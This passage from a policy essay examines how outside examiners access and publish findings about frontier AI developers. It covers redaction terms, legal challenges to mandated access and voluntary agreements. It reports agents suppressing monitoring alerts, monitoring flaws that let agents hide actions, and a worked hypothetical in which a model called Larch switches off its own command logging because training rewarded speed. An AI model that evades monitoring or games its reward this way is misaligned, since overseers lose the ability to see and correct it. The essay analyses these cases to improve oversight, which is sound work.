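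Secrecy would have been worse, because a developer's staff can use a snapshot before customers see the finished model, and Apollo Research's advice covered that use too. An access rule could reduce the confusion by requiring examiners to repeat the tests on the released model and publish both results together. Apollo now makes similar comparisons. It compared deception and sabotage in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with those in pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models.

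### What unfavourable findings have cost developers

No AI developer is publicly known to have lost customers or market value because of an examiner's finding, leaked or published, and no such finding is publicly known to have been the main cause of a lawsuit. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, two months before it published Apollo's warning, and at $183 billion in September. The September valuation might have been higher without the warning, but any damage was too small to notice.

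Developers can also point to Google's chatbot Bard to show that a small, vivid mistake can make investors panic. In February 2023, Bard made a factual error in an advertisement, and the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion in a day. The shares recovered within months. The case is weak evidence of how investors would react to a finding about an unreleased checkpoint, because Google was about to offer Bard to the public.

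The closest example of a legal consequence of disclosure is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, filed on 16 November 2026. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety. He relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its admission in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

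IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint says about 700 agents took part in the attack, which is close to the figure METR and Redwood published in August. The examiners' work may therefore have helped the state, but the case arises from a real attack and would exist without that work.

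No court has ruled on the claims. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Orders to give up profits and change its business practices could cost far more.

Secrecy carries a legal risk, since Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. But developers' lawyers have some reason for caution, because Charnock and colleagues warn that incident reports and board minutes may become subject to compelled disclosure once a developer shares them with an examiner.

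OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A company that gives examiners access can look worse than a rival that doesn't. A mandate covering every large developer would remove much of this unfairness.

### The dispute over publication terms

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its account relies on two unnamed people, who said that the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

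The companies confirmed part of the report. Anthropic said that the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide on their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides establish a working relationship. An examiner who needs approval lacks editorial independence, and a new firm may be especially reluctant to start a dispute. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

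The value of OpenAI's promise depends on what counts as confidential. According to Charnock and colleagues, in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. Almost everything an examiner learns inside a company is nonpublic, so a redaction right this broad could remove nearly as much as a right of approval. With redaction, though, the examiner can at least tell readers that something is missing.

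METR and Redwood also described a pressure outside any contract. Reuters reports that they worried developers might stop inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that they acknowledged this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They told readers that they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received.

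This admission is credible because it reflects poorly on the examiners. Outsiders can't tell how much the report was softened. This should be less of a concern under a mandate, because a developer couldn't respond to a harsh report by refusing the next examination.

The public learned much less from METR and Redwood's other work at OpenAI that summer, a test of how well the company monitors its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the groups couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

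Even the summary contained serious findings. Agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this, so the public has to rely on the company's claim. Both groups said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

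Apollo's terms for its four-month assessment at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, are an improvement. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Limits on redaction don't help with material that Apollo never sees, although Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess.

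The terms also let Apollo publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction is partly reasonable, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or out of date. But it also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm something true that it would rather keep quiet.

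Some remarks may never reach Apollo. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that none of OpenAI's outside assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

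A law could keep the useful part of attestation by adding a deadline. The developer would have, say, ten working days to confirm or correct an employee's statement. If it did neither, the examiner could publish the statement as unconfirmed, without naming the employee. Some false statements would still get into reports, but only if the developer had not corrected them by the deadline.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

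Employees will tell examiners less if they think they could lose their jobs for it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

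The researchers dispute this explanation. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies ever sharing any.

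OpenAI says it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, as Mowshowitz records in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, possibly for legal reasons, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking to examiners, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An engineer who doesn't know what they may tell an examiner has good reason to say as little as possible. The three researchers asked OpenAI, in a letter to its safety leadership, to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

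An access law could require the developer to write such rules before an examination starts, and forbid the developer from punishing employees who follow them in good faith. The developer could still dismiss someone who gave its training data to a rival. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that agreements with examiners should expressly preserve any whistleblowing rights.

### Findings that governments kept back

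Taking the decision away from developers doesn't guarantee that the public will see the findings, because governments suppress them too. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government implemented a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources for the instruction. The centre continued testing, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

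The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre was still not publishing its research in November, and that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the government could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

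The government has also been secretive about how it arranges the tests. In May, the Commerce Department took down details of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but kept it private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

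National security can justify withholding the details of a cyberattack, but it hardly justifies the centre publishing nothing. Developers don't seem to have asked for the halt, since OpenAI and other companies urged officials to preserve the centre's power.

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, in an exercise run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found 139 new ways around the safeguards. NIST never published the report on the exercise. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a WIRED investigation, says that people familiar with the matter said NIST withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that similar studies had also been very difficult to publish under President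 Biden. Company representatives who attended the exercise could learn from it, but other developers couldn't.

These accounts rely mostly on unnamed sources, and none identifies a case of officials suppressing a dangerous finding about a current model. They are still good evidence against giving a government sole control over publication. In the EU, Regulation 2026/1755 binds the Commission's experts to confidentiality, so the Commission would presumably decide what the public sees.

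A law could require the regulator to publish each report by a fixed date, except for any specific part that a named official gave a written reason for withholding. If the official cited national security, a judge could read the withheld part in private and decide whether the reason was genuine.

### Four levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure.

| Level | What the public learns | Main advantage | Main weakness |
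|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, not even that an examination took place | Publication can't expose anything | The developer faces no public pressure to fix problems |
| Statement | The developer's name, and the purpose and dates of the examination | The public knows that outsiders looked | People may assume that the developer passed |
| Summary report | Also the main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | There is less to write and redact | Readers can't check the evidence |
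| Detailed report | Also the methods, evidence and unresolved questions | Other researchers can check the reasoning and learn from it | There is more to redact and argue about |

They recommend the most detailed level for embedded assessments. The developer could correct errors and request redactions on narrow grounds. The examiner would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would also publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations, or explain why it rejected them.

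METR's *Frontier Risk Report* drew on nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had a right to approve the text. METR still removed some of the supporting context without marking each omission, so readers of even a long report like this one know that something is missing but not where.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the examination's purpose and dates. This might persuade more developers to take part, but it would also let them reduce any damaging report to a statement of its purpose and dates.

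Readers would learn to distrust those statements. Suppose examiners complete 100 assessments and 30 find serious problems. Developers block those 30 reports, along with 10 favourable ones that contain real secrets. A bare statement replaces each blocked report, so a reader who sees one should put the chance of a serious problem at 75% (30 of 40). The 10 developers who were only protecting secrets would look guilty, and the public still wouldn't know what was wrong with the other 30. An exit clause may be acceptable in exchange for voluntary access, but a mandate doesn't have to offer one.

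### One finding at each level

Suppose examiners run 400 hacking exercises on each of three versions of Larch and watch for attempts to avoid oversight. Larch Midpoint turns off logging of its own commands in 12 of its 400 runs, or 3%. Larch Release does this in two runs, and the production system in none.

The examiners also learn the exact command that Larch used. They trace the behaviour to a secret grading formula that rewarded speed, since Larch worked faster by not keeping records. The test network was a copy of a real bank's. An engineer tells them that her team noticed the behaviour six weeks earlier and continued training without telling the company's head of safety.

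The developer asks the examiners to remove everything except the result for the production system. The table shows how a law based on the four harms would deal with the request.

| Part of the finding | Ground for redaction | Who decides | What the detailed report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results for the three versions | None | The examiners | All three results, labelled by version |
| The exact command | Useful to attackers | An independent reviewer, if the two sides disagree | A general description now, and the command once the developer has fixed the flaw |
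| The grading formula | Trade secret | An independent reviewer, if the two sides disagree | The fact that training rewarded speed, without the formula |
| The bank's name | Third-party confidentiality | The developer, unless the examiners object | "A bank" |
| The engineer's account | None | The examiners, after the developer has had ten working days to respond | Her account without her name, and the developer's response |

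An opinion piece in the Financial Express proposes a reviewer with security expertise who decides what to withhold when disclosure could enable harm. The public would still learn the examiner's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and whether there was a material disagreement. Under a mandate, the reviewer should be independent of the developer, the examiners and the officials responsible for the examination, so that no side judges its own request.

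The developer might argue that even the words "rewarded speed" reveal its method. The reviewer would ask whether a competitor could build anything with that information. It probably couldn't, since rewarding speed is an obvious idea and the value lies in the formula. The developer might also claim that the Midpoint result would mislead customers. The reviewer would keep the result and check that the production system's result appeared next to it. If the command still worked on another of the developer's systems, the reviewer would agree to delay publication but set a final date, so that the developer couldn't postpone it forever by never fixing the flaw.

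With no disclosure, the developer might fix the flaw, but nobody outside would know it had existed. With a statement, the public would learn only that examiners spent four weeks testing whether Larch evades monitoring. Some customers would find this reassuring, although the examiners had found that Larch sometimes evades monitoring.

In a summary, the examiners could write that an intermediate version sometimes switched off its activity log, that the released model did so less often, and that they never saw it happen with the product's safeguards on. This is accurate and hard to misread, but "sometimes" could mean 3% or 30%. The summary might also omit the engineer's account. Charnock and colleagues warn that examiners may be pressured to leave out a near miss because it caused no harm.

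The detailed report would let readers check how strong the evidence is. If Midpoint and Release were equally likely to switch off the log, a difference as large as 12 runs to two would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The production system's perfect score is less conclusive. It doesn't show that the safeguards always work, because a system that switched off the log in 0.7% of runs would still have about a 6% chance of never doing so in 400 runs.

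The examiners would probably want to print one of Midpoint's transcripts. The most dramatic of the 12 would get the most attention and be the least typical, so they should choose one at random and tell readers that they did. A newspaper may still report that Larch turns off its own monitoring, but the developer could then point to the production system's result in the examiners' report. Once the developer says it has fixed the flaw, the examiners should repeat the 400 runs and publish the new result and the command.

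## Trade-secret and constitutional challenges to a mandate

A developer that thinks a regulator has demanded or published too much can go to court. In the United States, it would probably argue that the government has taken its property, conducted an unreasonable search or forced it to speak. In the EU, it would argue that the Commission asked for more than it needed or failed to keep information confidential. No court is publicly known to have ruled on a law that compels access to an AI model, so both sides have to argue from cases about pesticides, cigarettes, hotels and medicines.

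Much depends on what the regulator does with its findings. The regulator could inspect Larch, including its secret grading formula, under either a confidential rule or a publication rule, but only the publication rule would let it publish everything it learned.

### Disclosure as a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides so that it could sell them, and a later law let the agency disclose some of that data. The Court considered the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and whether it interfered with "reasonable investment-backed expectations", meaning what the owner could fairly count on when it invested.

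The decision depended on whether Monsanto could expect its data to stay confidential. Between 1972 and 1978 the law had promised to keep such secrets confidential, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto submitted its later data knowing that the agency might disclose it. The Court left the law in place and told Monsanto to seek compensation. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, incorrectly writes that the Court struck down part of the law.

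Tobacco companies did better in Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002). A federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that required them to give the state their ingredient lists and allowed it to publish the lists if this "could reduce risks to public health". Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but according to Hattingh, the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from the long American practice of letting them keep ingredients secret. No single opinion had a majority, which makes the case a weaker precedent.

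The confidential rule should usually survive this test. A trade secret loses its legal protection when it reaches people who have no duty to keep it confidential, and the regulator's examiners would have that duty. Publication would end that protection. If exclusive use of Larch's grading formula is worth $50 million a year, and rivals would need two years to discover it themselves, publication would cost the developer about $100 million.

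A developer that trained Larch after the publication rule took effect would have a weaker claim because it knew the terms, but the claim might survive. Monsanto received permission to sell a pesticide, a dangerous product, in exchange for its data. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could demand property in return. The developer would argue that selling Larch is no more a special benefit than selling raisins, and the state would respond that Larch is a dangerous product like Monsanto's pesticide.

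The state could also cite two older Supreme Court cases. Corn Products v. Eddy (1919) held that a syrup maker had no constitutional right to sell its product without fairly telling buyers what was in it, and National Fertilizer v. Bradley (1937) upheld a law that required a chemical analysis on every package. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) argues that this reasoning could extend to AI audits, though Farley and Lansang don't expect courts to adopt it immediately. A fertiliser label discloses what is in the bag but not how the factory made it, so these cases give more support for publishing how often Larch switches off its logs than for publishing the formula that taught it to do so.

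Requiring a developer to let examiners work inside its offices could separately be challenged as a taking of property. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. The Court said that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, so inspections by regulators should withstand such a challenge. A developer might still argue that a private team working there for four months is doing more than inspecting.

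### Inspection as a search

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the city because hoteliers could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The city could still inspect the registers if it allowed that review, and officers who feared tampering could guard a register in the meantime.

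The Court recognises an exception for closely regulated industries, but in Patel it listed only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. AI development is very unlikely to qualify soon.

Both rules would therefore fail if the regulator could fine a developer on the spot for refusing access. This is easy to fix by giving the developer a few days to object to a judge, who would check whether the demand was limited in scope, relevant to its purpose and specific. A request for Larch Release, Larch Midpoint and the training records between them should pass more easily than a request for every file the company has. An order to preserve the checkpoints would prevent deletion while the judge decided, and the judge could authorise surprise identity checks in advance for the whole examination.

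Publication adds little to this objection, because the Fourth Amendment governs the search, not what the regulator later does with the results. But the prospect of publication gives the developer a stronger reason to object early, since a court can't make a published formula secret again.

### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and courts apply one of three tests. Strict scrutiny requires a law to be the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test applies to laws that require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product. Such a law need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest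 and not unduly burdensome.

The closest recent precedent is *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Oregon requires drug makers to explain certain price rises to a state agency and report their costs and profits. The agency posts the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. Two of the three judges upheld the whole reporting requirement under intermediate scrutiny. The third would have applied strict scrutiny to the part about pricing strategy.

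The majority saw good reasons to treat required reports to a government more leniently than required statements made directly to the public, because otherwise thousands of routine reporting rules could be in doubt. But it didn't need to adopt that approach, so lower courts aren't bound to follow it.

In NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), the same appeals court applied strict scrutiny even to confidential reports, which online companies had to write on the risk of exposing children to harmful content. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), it objected to a law that made social networks report how they moderated politically contested categories of content. A regulator that ordered Larch's developer to explain its policy on hate speech would face the same objection. By contrast, the developer doesn't have to say anything when examiners run their own hacking exercises on Larch.

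Under the publication rule, the answer depends on who publishes. Courts have repeatedly treated publication by the state as less intrusive than forcing a company to publish the message itself. A developer forced to print "unsafe" on Larch's home page could compare itself to the sellers of the weedkiller glyphosate. Scientists disagreed about whether glyphosate causes cancer, and the Ninth Circuit rejected a compulsory cancer warning for it, suggesting that the state use its own website instead. Farley and Lansang predict that courts would treat unfavourable audit results as factual. That seems likely for a score of 40 out of 100, but less so for a verdict that the model is dangerous.

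Having the regulator publish the findings therefore solves most of the speech problem, but it doesn't solve the property problem, because publication still reveals any trade secrets in the findings to rivals.

| Challenge | Confidential inspection | Inspection followed by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Taking of property | Weak, because the secret survives | Strong if the report reveals a secret that the developer could expect to keep; weak if it covers only the model's behaviour |
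| Unreasonable search | Strong, unless the developer can object before it faces a penalty | Much the same |
| Compelled speech | Weak for tests; stronger for reports that ask for opinions | Also weak if the regulator publishes its own findings; stronger if the developer must publish them |

A law that requires only confidential reporting can unintentionally make the information public. The Ninth Circuit noted that public-records laws may make reported information available even if the reporting statute doesn't provide for publication. The access law should therefore exempt the developer's trade secrets from public-records requests.

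### What courts have decided about AI

The first major test concerns training data. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company calling the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime". On 4 March, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues.

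The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling on xAI's challenge, which is more cautious than that headline. The judge found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, but had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" under intermediate scrutiny. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that, on the property claim, the judge accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's claim too abstract. The law firm Jones Walker points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty, which didn't help xAI. A developer that could identify a particular secret, such as Larch's grading formula, would have a better case.

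xAI also argued that the law was too vague. The judge was not persuaded at this stage, because a list of required topics follows the phrase "high-level summary", and the list doesn't have to be complete. By the same reasoning, an access law that listed base models, released versions and side branches would probably be clear enough, while one that demanded only "the original model" would be at greater risk.

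On appeal, xAI argues that the Oregon decision doesn't apply because it concerned reports to an agency, whereas California requires disclosure directly to the public. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit supporting California, replies that this distinction doesn't affect the points at issue. Unlike xAI, the drug makers' trade association, PhRMA, argued in the Oregon case that courts should treat both kinds of disclosure alike. Developers who oppose every mandate might prefer PhRMA's argument, since xAI's makes confidential inspection easier to defend. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP expected a ruling on the appeal by the end of the year.

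PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to take the Oregon case. In June 2026 the justices invited the federal government's views, which they do for about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they receive each term (Morgan 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* lists two questions, one about the speech test and one about whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets. A win for PhRMA on the trade-secret question could help AI developers resist publication.

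The Ninth Circuit also rejected PhRMA's property claim, but PhRMA had challenged every possible use of Oregon's public-interest exception at once. By the end of 2023, drug makers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and the state had never released one. If the state did publish a company's secret, that company could still sue.

### When the exemption removes the content

Legislators can avoid most property claims by letting developers withhold their trade secrets. Hattingh argues that a transparency law with this exemption can end up requiring developers to disclose little. He examined bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan as they stood in September 2025. All four would have required developers to publish safety protocols but allowed them to redact trade secrets, a category that can cover almost any information that is valuable because competitors don't know it.

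Suppose a developer invents an efficient safety test that a competitor could copy from the basic idea alone. The developer could black out the entire procedure and still comply fully, but readers couldn't judge whether the test was any good. Doubtful trade-secret claims would succeed too, because the bills gave nobody a clear procedure for challenging them. Oregon's drug makers made 4,865 trade-secret claims in their first 1,112 reports, more than four per report. This suggests that companies use such exemptions freely, though it doesn't show that the claims were false.

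An unconditional exemption would also give developers a reason to expect secrecy, which they could cite against a later, stricter law, as Monsanto did. Hattingh therefore wants legislators to forbid trade-secret redactions of anything necessary to reasonably inform the public about catastrophic risks, and to let the state contest other redactions. "Necessary" is a stricter standard than Massachusetts's "could reduce risks", so his exception has a better chance of surviving in court. SB 53, as California enacted it, still lets developers redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

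An access law should exempt trade secrets only from publication. If a developer could also keep them from examiners, it could refuse to show the training formula that led Larch to switch off its logs.

### Limits on the European Commission

EU law allows the Commission to see trade secrets, but any demand for them must be proportionate. It must suit its purpose, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit. If the Commission can answer its question with log-probabilities, a demand for a copy of Larch's weights should fail. Article 78 of the AI Act also limits authorities to data that is strictly necessary. A court can judge the demand against the purpose stated in the access decision.

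European courts require less review before an inspection than Patel does. In Deutsche Bahn v Commission, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could inspect a company in a competition case without a judge's permission, because the courts could review the inspection fully afterwards. But it annulled two later inspections of Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion before they began the first. By the same reasoning, an examiner sent to test Larch's hacking skills shouldn't be told to look for pirated books in the training data.

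The EU treaties bind officials to professional secrecy even after they leave their jobs, and Article 78 of the AI Act extends confidentiality to everyone involved in applying the Act. The article expressly protects source code and trade secrets, with an exception for cases such as whistleblowing. Outsiders can request Commission documents under a separate regulation, but the Commission can refuse requests that would harm commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

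Here, too, the law restricts disclosure more than inspection. In AKZO Chemie v Commission (1986), the Commission had given a company's documents to a competitor that had complained about the company. The Court held that before disclosing such material, the Commission must give the company a reasoned decision on whether it is secret, and time to challenge that decision in court. By analogy, the developer of Larch should get a chance to stop the publication of its formula.

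A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul an access decision, normally within two months, but filing the case doesn't suspend the decision. The developer must apply separately for a suspension and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Facebook partly succeeded in 2020, when the Commission wanted a large set of internal documents for a competition case. The court's president ordered that documents likely to contain sensitive personal data go into a virtual data room, where a few officials could examine them with Facebook's lawyers present. A judge could impose similar conditions on access to Larch Helpful. If a secret leaked anyway, the developer could sue the EU for damages, but it would have to prove that a sufficiently serious breach of the law caused it an actual loss.

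## Whether voluntary access makes a mandate unnecessary

A developer that has agreed to an examination has little reason to challenge it in court. Many objectors therefore conclude that access should always be voluntary. 2026 was a fairly good test of this idea, because the two best-known developers promised outsiders more access than any regulator had yet ordered.

### The case for agreement

Developers show more to people they trust. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside testing as something the company invites, partly to build trust in its own evaluations. Such invitations have given testers fairly raw access. METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, along with a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards, and saw the model's raw reasoning. A willing developer can also mention a strange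 training run that no outsider would have known to ask about, while one acting under an order may hand over only what the order lists.

Agreements are also easier to change. If the examiners of Larch find in their second week that they need a checkpoint nobody had listed, a willing developer can load it that day, whereas under Regulation 2026/1755 the European Commission might have to issue a new decision.

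Laws are slow to pass and to enforce. Amodei (2026) warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could change enormously in the several years Congress can take to act. On 12 September he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and a METR team had started by 15 October, 33 days later. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models until two years later. Four months after that, there was still no public sign that the Commission had examined one.

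Some objectors also fear that a mandate would make developers record and share less. An engineer who suspects that Larch is hiding something may not write it down if a regulator can demand the note. Requiring the company to keep its checkpoints wouldn't solve this, because a law can't make people write candid messages. The concern is plausible, but there is little evidence of how large the effect would be. Voluntary openness carries some of the same risk, since California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on what the company published.

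The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* uses the objection about small developers' costs to argue that Anthropic would gain from the regulation it has asked for. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the largest developers will give enough access without a law.

### What outsiders reached in 2026

METR's March assessment at Anthropic covered the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The METR researcher looked for ways an agent could act without being caught and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic then fixed. Because the assessment tested the company's defences, it provides little evidence of how dangerous a model would be without them.

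OpenAI allowed a similar test from 21 July to 11 August. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, under escort and on OpenAI's devices. The two organizations found serious weaknesses in the monitoring. But they assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, and they didn't verify the company's later fixes.

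The British government's AI Security Institute had the same difficulty with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had dealt with a problem in the safeguards, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final settings blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The institute couldn't properly test those settings itself, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

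In both cases the examiners had good access at first but lacked it when they needed to check a repair. A developer preparing a release has little time for another round of tests, and if the agreement covers only the first round, the examiners have no right to a second. A mandate could give them the right to retest, limited to the faults they had already reported.

### The September pledges

The most ambitious promises came after the Hugging Face attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

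Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the final checkpoint isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Catching it depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an examiner can't see by querying the model. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument, because the agents responsible were running in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

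On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The table compares the agreements, as OpenAI, the assessors and press reports describe them, with what employee-like access would ordinarily mean.

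| Item | Employee-like access | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any model that staff doing similar work can use | Apollo: selected released and unreleased models. Transluce: approved models. Goodfire: "deep access" to internal models. METR: models from one large training run |
| Checkpoints | Any that such staff can load | Apollo can query selected checkpoints. METR can sample relevant ones from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
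| Code | The code such staff use, including training code | Apollo gets relevant code. OpenAI lists source code among the resources assessors may receive |
| Staff | Private conversations with anyone relevant | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest some. Transluce can talk to approved researchers |
| Internal messages | The channels colleagues use to discuss the work | None, according to Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale |

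The biggest shortfalls are in access to staff and messages, and Apollo's task shows why that access matters. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo can test the second claim by querying models, but it can't settle the third without knowing what employees noticed. If an engineer at Larch's developer wrote to a colleague that Larch had switched off its log again, and nobody filed a formal report, an assessor without access to messages might never find out.

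UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and any available reasoning. That is far more than an ordinary customer can see. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, so an evaluator who finds something worrying outside that scope would have to ask permission to pursue it.

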